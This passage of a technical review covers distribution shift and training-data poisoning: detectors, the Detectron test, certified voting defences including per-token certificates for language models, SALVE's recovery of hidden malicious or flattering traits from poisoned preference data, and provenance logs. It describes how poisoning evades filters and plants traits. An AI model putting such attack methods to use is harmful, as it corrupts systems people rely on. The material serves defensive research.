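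On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning, average coverage was 90.2% when the settings in use matched those at calibration. When they differed, it fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% for the worst combination. Coverage fell because the scores depend on the model's probabilities, which change with the settings. Suppose a model slightly prefers a wrong answer and gives the right one a probability of 27% at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 0.5, that probability falls to 1.8%. A prediction set that keeps every answer with a probability of at least 20% would then include the right answer at a temperature of 2 but not at 0.5.

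Coverage fell less on the other three tasks, and some changes of settings raised it. Calibrating separately for each combination of settings and using the most cautious threshold restored the target coverage in nearly all cases, but made the prediction sets larger. Weighting by the density ratio w would not help, because w is 1 for every input.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Another approach is to flag inputs that the model should not handle. Many detectors look for unusual inputs, but the model can still be right on an unusual input. If portable scans differed from fixed-machine ones only in brightness, a detector might flag them all even though the model read them correctly. A model can also misread a scan that looks ordinary. In the scanner example, flagging every portable scan at the new hospital would catch 95% of the model's mistakes, but the model would be right on 70% of the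 flagged scans.

Researchers call the search for inputs from another distribution "out-of-distribution detection". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that common detectors are unsuited even to this narrower task. Some detectors measure how far an input's features inside a trained network are from those of the training data, and others measure how uncertain the network is about the label. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns whatever features separate the two. Training does not require it to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane, so an aeroplane may have features similar to those of the training images and get a confident label.

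Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard detector based on feature distance rated a random dog as more unusual than a random familiar image only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped.

They also measured how much information the features contain by training a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which real detectors cannot do because they do not see the unfamiliar images in advance. On difficult test sets even this classifier made many mistakes, which no detector using the same features can avoid. Real detectors did worse, partly because they gave weight to irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features improved the distance-based detector by over 10 points on average,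 but which features were useful depended on the kind of unfamiliar image.

Detectors based on uncertainty have a different problem, which is that uncertainty does not reliably indicate an unfamiliar input. A familiar photograph that shows several objects has more than one reasonable label, so the network is uncertain about it. Yet the network was as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of its classes, as about familiar images. Across 14 image classifiers, detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

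In a language test, a model trained on MultiNLI sentence pairs accepted over 95% of pairs from SNLI. Li and colleagues count this as a failure because the pairs come from another dataset. But the task is the same, so the model could be right about many of them, and a user who cares about wrong answers might not want them flagged.

### Larger models and training on outliers

Larger models trained on more data learn more varied features, which improves detection, but slowly. The largest model that Li and colleagues tested was trained on internet-scale image data. On images that resemble ImageNet's but belong to new classes, even a detector that made the best use of this model's features would rate a random familiar image as more unusual than a random new one over 5% of the time. Existing detectors did considerably worse.

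Outlier exposure trains a network to be uncertain on a set of unfamiliar images, much as Hein and colleagues did with noise. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it improved the detection of most kinds of new objects, but not of handwritten digits, which did not resemble the outliers used in training. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects, because the network had learned to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs. A developer who wants a model to classify scans from another hospital could therefore make it less accurate on them by training it to recognize such scans as unfamiliar.

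Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar limitation. The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

Averaging over plausible models does not solve the problem either, because the models' predictions increasingly agree as training data grows. In one test, detection got worse with more data. Estimating p(x), how common an input x is under P, is also not enough. Deciding whether x comes from another distribution Q requires comparing p(x) with how common x is under Q. This comparison is again the density ratio, which requires some knowledge of Q.

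### Testing a batch for harmful shift

A developer with even a small batch of new inputs can test whether the training data determine the answers on them. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) turned Rejectron's search for disagreement into a practical test of this, the Detectron, which needs no labels for the new inputs. They define a harmful shift as one that may make the model less accurate.

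1. Train a second classifier of the same kind as the deployed one. Reward it for giving the right labels on the training data and for contradicting the deployed classifier on the new inputs. As in Rejectron, a single training label must count for more than the whole new batch.
2. Set aside the new inputs on which the two classifiers disagree, and train another classifier to contradict the deployed one on the rest. Use up to five such classifiers, and record the share of the batch on which any of them disagreed.
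3. Repeat the procedure 100 times with batches of the same size from P that the deployed classifier has not seen.
4. Raise an alarm if the disagreement on the new batch is greater than on 95% of the batches from P.

If the new inputs resemble the training data, a classifier can hardly disagree with the deployed one on them without also making mistakes on the training data. It can disagree easily if the training data do little to constrain its predictions on the new inputs. The comparison with batches from P is necessary because a flexible network can learn to disagree on almost anything if it trains for long enough. The threshold in the last step keeps the false alarm rate at about 5%.

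A variant uses the uncertainty of the classifiers' averaged predictions instead of the share of disagreements, and it usually detected shifts more often. The table shows how often this variant detected a real shift, with the best result of seven competing methods in brackets. The shifts were from CIFAR-10 to a newly collected version, between hospitals in images of possibly cancerous tissue, and between health systems in records of heart patients.

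| Data | 10 new inputs | 20 new inputs | 50 new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 35% (33%) | 56% (52%) | 92% (74%) |
| Tissue images | 97% (42%) | 100% (62%) | 100% (89%) |
| Heart patients | 45% (15%) | 88% (51%) | 100% (98%) |

With ten tissue images, the test almost always detected the change of hospital. Its advantage was small with ten or twenty photographs, where the shift is subtle, and nearly disappeared with 50 heart patients. Each figure comes from 100 random batches, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

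The deployed models were clearly less accurate after all three shifts, so the figures measure how often the test detects a harmful shift, but not how often it raises no alarm for a harmless one. An alarm also does not show how many answers are wrong, although inputs that caused disagreement early in the procedure tended to be ones the model had misclassified. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that the test may miss harmful shifts if the training data leave the classifier underspecified, which D'Amour and colleagues found to be common in neural networks. Such a network could disagree easily even on inputs from P, and a shift would then add little disagreement.

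## Defences for training data that may have been tampered with

An attacker can tamper with training data by adding, altering or removing examples. A defence against one kind of tampering may be useless against another, and inspecting the remaining examples cannot directly show that others are missing.

| Defence | Added or altered examples | Removed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Removing outliers | Catches careless attacks | No protection |
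| Robust statistics | Limits the average damage | Limits the average damage, in theory |
| Voting over separate parts of the data | Protects single predictions up to a known number of changes | The same, if the split treats each example separately |
| Searching for a hidden trait | Can reveal a trait that the whole dataset conveys | Can reveal the same kind of trait in selected data |
| Comparison with verified examples | Catches examples that resemble known poisoned ones | No protection |
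| Provenance records | Reveal changes made after recording | Reveal deletions made after recording |

### Removing outliers

The simplest defence is to discard training examples that look unusual and train on the rest. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang calculated how much damage an attacker can do despite this filter in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds poisoned examples equal in number to a fraction ε of the clean examples, but cannot alter or remove the clean ones. The filter discards examples too far from the average of their class, and the developer trains a linear classifier on the rest.

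Their bound rests on three facts:

1. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean examples is at most its loss on the clean and poisoned examples together.
2. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so this total is no higher than that of any other model h.
3. Every poisoned example has to pass the filter, so it adds no more than the largest loss that h has on any allowed example.

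Therefore, for every model h,

trained model's clean loss ≤ clean loss of h + ε × largest loss of h on any allowed example

For example, suppose some model has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and at most 0.2 on anything that passes the filter. If the attacker adds 30% poisoned data, the trained model's loss on the clean data is at most 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. The researchers search for the model that gives the lowest bound, and the worst allowed examples they find during the search form an attack. The bound is approximate because it assumes that the test loss is close to the clean training loss and that the filter discards no important clean examples.

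The results depended heavily on the dataset. With a filter that used the true class averages, no attack raised the test error above 4% on handwritten 1s and 7s or on photographs of dogs and fish, even with 30% poisoned data. The certified limits were 7% and 10%. On film reviews, however, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, many of them irrelevant to the verdict, so an attacker has many ways to build a harmful example that passes the filter.

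A real developer has to estimate the class averages from the poisoned data. Adding 30% poisoned data could then shift the averages enough to let much worse examples through, and the error on digits rose to 40%. The digit classifier remained safe with up to 5% poisoned data.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed three attacks that evade five common filters. A filter that discards points far from their nearest neighbours fails if the attacker puts several poisoned points close together. Against filters based on class averages, the attacker searches for the most harmful points within the permitted distance. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error on spam detection from 3% to 24% and on film reviews from 12% to 29%. The filters stopped every older attack the researchers tested, so a defence that stops existing attacks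 may still fail against an attacker who knows about it.

Filters do little better against subtle attacks on single targets than against attacks that try to raise the overall error. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), which altered correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs, a filter that discarded 500 images caught 248 poisoned ones, while discarding 500 at random caught 200.

Filtering can make an omission attack worse. If an attacker removes 190 of the 200 portable scans in the scanner example, the remaining ten look more unusual, and an outlier filter may discard them too.

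### Filtering along directions of high variance

Outliers are hard to find in data with many features because genuine examples are also far from the average. Suppose each example has 10,000 independent features with standard deviation 1. A typical genuine example is about 100 units from the average. Now suppose an attacker places 1% of the data 100 units from the average, all in the same direction. Each poisoned example is at a normal distance, but together they move the average by 1 unit.

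The poisoned examples also raise the variance in the direction they shift the average, from 1 to about 100, which is easy to detect. In general, if a share ε of the data moves the average by s, those examples must lie about s/ε away, which adds about ε × (s/ε)² = s²/ε to the variance. A developer can therefore limit the shift to roughly σ√ε by removing examples until no direction has a variance much above σ², the variance of the clean data. With 1% poisoned data, that is about a tenth of a standard deviation, regardless of the number of features.

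Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, apply this idea to training. They examine each example's gradient, the vector that shows how a small change in the model's parameters would affect the loss on that example. Poisoned examples can move the model far only if their gradients are large and point in a similar direction. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train the model on all the data.
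2. Compute every example's gradient, subtract the average gradient, and find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
3. Score each example by its squared component in that direction.
4. If the scores add up to more than a threshold, pick a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, discard the examples above it, and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

The random cutoff makes an example's chance of removal proportional to its score. If the poisoned examples account for most of the variance, the algorithm on average removes more poisoned examples than genuine ones.

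The guarantee requires that the gradients of the genuine examples have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, for every setting of the parameters, and that their average is close to the true average gradient. With probability at least 90%, the algorithm then finds parameters where the gradient of the true average loss has size at most a constant times σ√ε, plus the imprecision of the training procedure. If the loss is convex, a small gradient means that the loss is close to its minimum. For a neural network, the gradient can also be small at a poor solution. The bound does not depend on the number of features, but more features require more data.

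With 1% of the training data poisoned, a spam classifier had an error of 7.4% with Sever and 13.4% to 20.5% with other filters, compared with 3% without poisoning. In a drug-design task with 10% of the training data poisoned, the mean squared error was 1.42 with Sever and 1.51 to 2.33 with the other filters, compared with 1.23 without poisoning.

The theorem also covers an attacker who replaces genuine examples, although the experiments only involved adding poisoned ones. But the guarantee is about the average loss. An omission attack on one input hardly changes that average, so it can succeed without violating the guarantee.

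### Voting over separate parts of the data

Voting can protect individual predictions. In Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the developer divides the training data into k parts, trains one classifier on each, and combines their predictions by voting.

Each example's content determines which part of the training data it goes into. For images, the part's number is the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by k. Adding or removing an example therefore changes only one part and at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After r such changes, a lead of g votes is still at least g − 2r.

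For example, suppose 620 of 1,000 classifiers vote for "healthy" and 300 for "diseased". The lead is 320 votes, so adding or removing 160 training examples can at most produce a tie at 460 votes each. The prediction survives 160 such changes if the tie-breaking rule favours "healthy", and 159 otherwise. Altering an example counts as a removal plus an addition and can affect two parts, so the prediction survives about 80 alterations.

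This certificate needs no assumptions about the data or the kind of classifier. It is valid even if the developer computes it after the attack: if the attacker made no more than the certified number of changes, the original data would have produced the same prediction. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger would not work without poisoned data.

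The certificate covers deleted examples only if the developer assigns each remaining example to a part independently of the other examples. If the developer instead cut an ordered list of 10,000 scans into 1,000 blocks of ten, deleting the first scan would move one scan across every boundary and change every block. Preprocessing that draws on the whole training set can also invalidate the certificate. Levine and Feizi had to correct code that rescaled the images in each part using averages from the whole training set, because a single poisoned image could have affected every classifier through those averages.

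The table shows what must be given up to get the guarantee. The certified number is the largest number of training examples that can be added or removed with at least half of all test images still guaranteed a correct prediction.

| Data | Parts | Images per part | Certified number | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
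| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | None | 44.5% | 23.2% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

The certificate can never exceed k/2, so certifying against many changes requires many parts. But more parts leave each classifier with less data, and on CIFAR-10 the vote is far less accurate than an ordinary network, which classifies over 90% of the images correctly. Even with this loss of accuracy, the typical certificate covers only nine changes, far fewer than the 223 removals that the omission experiments' budget would allow.

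Voting hurts accuracy especially badly for rare groups. If the developer of the scanner model divides the data into 1,000 parts, the 200 portable scans end up in at most 200 of them. At least 800 classifiers therefore never train on a portable scan, and their votes decide the result. They could agree on a wrong diagnosis by a wide margin, and that diagnosis would then receive a large certificate.

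### Better certificates

Reusing data can improve the certificates. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) assigns each training example to several classifiers in a fixed pattern, so the developer still knows which votes a change to the data can affect.

Much larger certificates are possible if the attacker can only change labels. All the classifiers can then learn features from the full set of unlabelled images, and only the labels need to be divided among them. Levine and Feizi split the CIFAR-10 labels into 1,000 parts and certified half of the test images against 392 false labels, with an accuracy of 89%.

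The standard certificate assumes that one change is always enough to flip a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many false labels each classifier can withstand. If ten classifiers vote eight to two, the standard certificate covers at most three false labels. But if flipping any one vote takes 50 false labels, an attacker needs at least 150 to produce a tie. On CIFAR-10, with the training data split into ten parts, this method certified up to 26.5% more false labels for the median test image than the standard method with 1,000 parts. However, the exact calculation applies to infinitely wide networks and covers only false labels.

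Small datasets remain a problem. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studied networks that classify linked items, such as papers that cite each other. When an attacker could change both labels and links, small datasets could be split into only about ten parts, and hardly any predictions were certified against even one change.

### Voting with language models

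Each token in a language model's answer depends on the ones before it, so if poisoning changes an early token, certificates for the later ones no longer apply. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore have an ensemble of models vote on each token before any model generates the next. The first n tokens are guaranteed to stay the same if the amount of poisoning is within the smallest of their certificates. They also certify a weaker property, that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output, which is often more useful because many changes of wording are harmless.

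In one experiment, 500 copies of a billion-parameter model were each fine-tuned on a separate set of 100 examples to choose among 150 software tools. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the ensemble choose a particular wrong tool. The ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one processor, compared with 0.3 for a single copy, though running the copies in parallel could remove the delay. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times as fast, but lowered its accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

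The certificates were much weaker for preference training with 20 parts. On average, the standard certificate covered about the first six tokens of an answer against one changed example, and at most half a token against nine. A more elaborate vote with a run-off raised these averages to about eight tokens and one token.

Voting also helped against an attack far larger than any of these certificates cover. When an attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention certain names, the highest success rate was 49% for a single model and 6% for an ensemble. These results all concern tampering with fine-tuning data, so an attacker who poisons the pretraining text could still affect every model in the ensemble.

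### Searching a dataset for a hidden trait

If a dataset conveys a trait only as a whole, reading its examples one at a time does not reveal the trait. Hu and colleagues selected preference data to make models flattering or malicious, and developed a method called SALVE to describe such traits in words.

The idea is to find a system prompt that explains the data. If a model generated a dataset while following a system prompt, then with enough data no other prompt makes the responses more probable. SALVE searches for this prompt in three steps:

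1. Put 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would normally go, and tune them to make the dataset as probable as possible without changing the model.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into text.
3. Build the text sentence by sentence. In each round, generate 16 continuations of each of the four best drafts, measure how well each explains the data, and keep the best four.

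Given number sequences generated by models told to love an animal, SALVE identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven standard prompt optimization methods never did. An older method that also asks the model to put the vectors into words succeeded in 17 runs.

For the selected preference data, the researchers used 256 vectors and looked for a prompt that made the model favour the preferred responses. One prompt recovered from the malicious data described an AI whose "sole purpose is to deliver maximum suffering to others". Another language model then read each recovered prompt and guessed how the trained model's behaviour would change. For almost every model tested, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that usually led to a correct guess. On randomly chosen preference data, correct guesses were very rare.

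Some recovered prompts also contained invented details, including a remark about carbohydrates in a prompt about flattery. The researchers tested only datasets they had built to have a hidden effect. They note that a single prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent effect. SALVE would probably miss an omission attack on one input, because such an attack does not give the model a general trait.

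### Cleaning from a few verified examples

A developer who has found some poisoned examples can look for others like them. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) did this for CIFAR-10 with only 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different set of photographs converts each image into features. SAGE then computes the share of poisoned images among the 22, giving more weight to those most similar to the image under test, and discards that image if the share is at least 50%.

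Against three clean-label attacks on single targets, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average. It reduced the attacks' success rate from between 15% and 100% of trials to at most 5%. SAGE discarded at most 2% of the training data, although a third to a half of those images were clean. A competing method had to discard about 40% of the data to get similar protection against one of the attacks. SAGE lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

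SAGE did worse in other tests. It reduced the success rates of four backdoor attacks from at least 90% to between 13% and 46%. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, it found only half of the poisoned images, though the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. SAGE also discarded roughly eight to ten times as many clean images when the verified clean images did not cover the classes evenly.

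SAGE depends on finding the first poisoned examples, which is difficult. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had subtle changes and correct labels. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against attackers who adapt to it, for example by making the poisoned images less similar to one another.

### Recording where the data came from

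Omissions from training data are easier to detect with a record made before the attack. For example, a hospital can log a cryptographic hash of each scan, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. If each log entry also includes a hash of the previous entry, deleting or altering an entry leaves a mismatch with the one that follows. The hospital can regularly publish the latest entry's hash so that nobody can secretly rebuild the log.

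The developer can then compare the training set with the complete log. Spot checks are much weaker. If 1% of the scans are missing, checking 300 random log entries has a 95% chance of finding a missing scan. But the removals that flipped a fifth of the predictions on CIFAR-10 came to only 0.08% of the data. With that share missing, 300 checks would have only a 21% chance, and reaching 95% would take about 3,700.

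A developer can choose selectively from a hospital's scans without the hospital's log revealing it. To prevent this, the developer can announce a selection rule in advance, such as using every scan whose fingerprint, combined with a random number, produces a new fingerprint ending in 7. If an independent party draws the number after the hospital has logged the scans, nobody can arrange for particular scans to be included or excluded, and an auditor can work out which scans should have been used. Because the rule is known, the developer can also calculate exact weights to correct any mismatch it creates.

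Fingerprints can also protect datasets that consist of web addresses. Han and colleagues cite a finding that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of image links, by buying expired domains. Fingerprints recorded when the list was compiled would reveal any images the attacker replaced, but would also flag images that their owners had changed for harmless reasons. Records cannot reveal tampering that happened before the first entry, such as someone deleting a scan from the machine before the hospital logged it.

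### Predictions that rest on very few examples

No training method can protect a prediction if the attacker controls all the evidence for it. Suppose five of 10,000 scans show a rare implant, and only these five reveal whether a shadow next to it means disease. If an attacker removes them, the remaining data are the same whether the answer is yes or no. If the attacker reverses their labels, the data look exactly as they would if the opposite rule were true. Without other information, no learner can do better than guessing in either case.

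*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) generalizes this argument. Suppose two possible rules produce distributions of labelled examples with a total variation distance of δ. A learner needs on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell the rules apart, and an attacker can make one look like the other by changing, on average, a share δ of the training set. In the implant example, δ is 0.05%, so the learner needs roughly 2,000 examples and the attacker has to change about five in every 10,000.

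The conjecture is that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. For 50,000 images and an input that takes 1,000 clean examples to get right, the limit would be about 50, up to a constant factor. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simplified problems, including classes with normally distributed features.

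If the conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defence when each classifier learns as efficiently as possible, and the way to improve it is to make the classifiers need less data. Training them on better-chosen altered copies of the images doubled the number of changes the defence is certified to withstand on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

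## Broader data, target labels and learning after deployment

The bounds for learners that must answer every input allow accuracy to fall a long way under a shift. Researchers have measured how far it falls in practice and which changes to the data or training reduce the drop.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a second test set for CIFAR-10. They took about 2,000 unused images from the collection the original images came from, followed the original labelling instructions, and matched the mix of subjects, including the share of stealth bombers among the aeroplanes. Every classifier they tested did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell from 93% to 85% for typical classifiers and from 97% to 93% for the best.

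The models ranked almost the same on the new test set as on the old one, and each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.6 extra points on the new one. Researchers had been tuning their models to the old set for years, but overfitting to it does not explain the drop, since it should have made the newest models lose the most. Small differences in how people chose the images probably caused the drop, although retuning the models recovered only about 0.6 points.

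In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in many other shifts. They plotted more than 3,000 models' accuracy on P against their accuracy on Q, after rescaling both axes. R² is the share of the variation in one rescaled accuracy that a straight-line fit on the other explains. The satellite and wildlife data come from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in real applications.

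| Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to re-collected images | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet to re-collected images | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, to later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, to new cameras (pretrained models) | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, to new cameras (models trained from scratch) | 63 | 0.536 |

A simple model shows how such lines can arise. Suppose the inputs of two classes form round, normally distributed clouds with centres at μ and −μ. A linear classifier then has accuracy Φ(z), where z is the distance from a centre to the boundary in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let the shift multiply the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also move the centres in a random direction. With many features, a random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary and hardly matters, so

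Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P)

If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy on P gets 81.5% on Q, and one with 99% gets 94.8%. The relation fails if an adversary picks the direction after seeing the classifiers.

The correlation between models' accuracy on the original data and on shifted data is also weak for some shifts that no adversary chose. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44, but it was 0.93 for noise with the same covariance as the images. The worst case was Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue samples for detecting breast cancer. Among models with 95% accuracy on samples from the original hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

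Later work found cases where the relation reverses. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features together can cause models that do better on P to do worse on Q. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compared a model specialized by reinforcement learning with its baseline. The specialized model did much better on data similar to its training data, but its lead shrank as the test data became less similar, and eventually the baseline did better.

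Held-out accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to choose between models when the shift is mild. It does not show how much accuracy will drop, and when the data come from a different hospital, it may not even show which model is best.

### Special training algorithms

Many researchers have designed training algorithms to withstand shifts. The standard test is domain generalization, in which a developer trains a model on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, then tests it on another, such as sketches, without having used any data from that domain beforehand.

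*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such algorithms with plain training, which minimizes the average loss over all the training data. The eight included the worst-case training of Sagawa and colleagues and several methods that align features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets and concluded that plain training was as good as the state of the art. On the dataset with sketches, its accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier published result. Part of that lead probably came from using a larger network and more varied altered copies of the images, but every algorithm in the study had these advantages.

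Earlier comparisons were unreliable partly because a developer has no data from the test domain for choosing settings, such as the strength of a penalty. Some papers did not explain how these settings were chosen, so the choice may have relied on test data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the later protocol still does not address pretrained weights, which may already contain information about the supposedly unseen domain.

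*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers a reason for the disappointing results. Most domain generalization algorithms add a penalty meant to reduce the gap in error between training and test domains. The error on a new domain is the training error plus this gap, so a penalty that narrows the gap by two points but raises the training error by three increases the error on the new domain by one point. The paper proposes minimizing the penalty only among models whose training error is as low as possible.

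In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks, using either plain training or one of eight special methods. The table's last column gives the accuracy of a model trained directly on data from the test domain.

| Task | Plain training | Best special method | Trained on the test domain |
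|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, new kitchen | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, new operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, new dataset | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which understates the gain on motor faults. But the table's figures are for the best method on each task, chosen after the results were known. The best method on kitchen actions did worse than plain training on motor faults, so a developer who had to choose in advance could have had no gain. Closing most of the remaining gap required data from the test domain.

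### More varied training data

Varied data has a better record than special algorithms. Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet did better on both P and Q than models trained from scratch. For satellite images, both groups followed the same line relating accuracy on P to accuracy on Q, so the pretrained models improved on Q only as much as their higher accuracy on P predicted. For wildlife photographs, the pretrained models followed a different line, possibly because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with new wildlife cameras, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly above.

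CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, loses much less accuracy than ordinary classifiers on new versions of ImageNet. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Alex Fang and coworkers (2022) tested the possible causes separately, including the amount of data, the captions and the training objective. A model trained the same way as CLIP, but on ImageNet photographs with their original captions, was no more robust than an ordinary classifier. The variety of CLIP's images explained most of its advantage.

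Varied training data probably helps because it extends the support of P. But a new source can add a shortcut, as happened when Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from two hospitals.

### A few labels from the target

A developer can use a few labelled inputs from Q to answer questions that no amount of data from P could answer. Suppose two Camelyon17 models are both right on 95% of samples from the original hospitals, but at a new hospital one is right on 50% and the other on 95%. With 50 labelled samples from the new hospital, the standard errors of the two accuracy estimates would be about 7 and 3 percentage points, so the developer would almost certainly pick the better model.

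Labelled examples that resemble the target data can also be used to repair a model with little computation. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took networks that had learned shortcuts and retrained only the last layer, on a small set of images in which the shortcut did not work. Accuracy on the worst group rose to about 93% for Waterbirds and 88% for CelebA, close to what Sagawa and colleagues achieved by training the whole network to do well on the worst group. The Waterbirds networks had therefore already learned to recognize the birds themselves, but their last layer relied too much on the background.

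The labels have to come from a representative sample, not just from patients whom doctors chose to test. They also describe Q only as it was when they were collected, and an adversary can change Q afterwards.

### Shift that a system causes itself

A system that acts can change its own inputs. Suppose a developer records an expert driver and trains a policy (a rule that picks an action for each situation) to imitate the recordings. The expert stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few views from its edge. A small steering error takes the car towards the edge, where the policy makes larger errors because it was trained on few such views. The right action for each view has not changed, so this is covariate shift, but here Q depends on the policy.

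Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how fast such errors can accumulate. If the policy errs with probability ε per step in situations that the expert visits, and a drive lasts T steps, the first error occurs at step t with probability at most ε. In the worst case, the car never returns to a familiar situation, and every later step is also an error. Summing over all t gives an average of up to about εT²/2 errors per drive. If ε is 0.01%, that is up to 0.5 errors in a drive of 100 steps and up to 50 in a drive of 1,000 steps.

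Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them, and add the answers to the training data.
4. Retrain on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

Like adversarial data collection over many rounds, DAgger gathers examples where the current model needs them. Suppose an expert who took over after any single error could limit the damage to u bad steps. The total number of bad steps in a run of T steps is then about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the policy itself produces. With the same ε and a u of 5, a drive of 1,000 steps has 0.5 bad steps on average instead of 50. In a kart-racing game, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of DAgger,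 while adding only more recordings of the expert brought no improvement.

In practice, the method requires letting a half-trained policy drive and having the expert judge situations without being in control. If an error is impossible to recover from, u can be as large as T, and the cost again grows with the square of T.

Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that plain imitation is often better than this analysis suggests. They treat a complete drive, rather than a single step, as one training example. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the developer chooses among a million policies that include the expert's. A policy that departs from the expert on a share p of drives has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of matching all n recorded drives. With 1,000 recorded drives, we can be 95% confident that any policy matching all of them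 departs from the expert on at most 1.7% of new drives, whether a drive has 100 steps or 10,000. The expected loss is at most 1.7% of the worst possible loss on a drive, so it grows no faster than T.

They also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, asking the expert more questions cannot improve this guarantee. But the guarantee requires a class of policies that contains the expert's and does not grow with the length of the drive. If the policy uses a separate rule for every step, the number of candidates grows exponentially with T, and the bound grows with T² again. The guarantee is also weaker for experts who vary their actions. DAgger therefore remains useful when the policy cannot copy the expert exactly, which is probably common with human experts.

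### How safety training carries over

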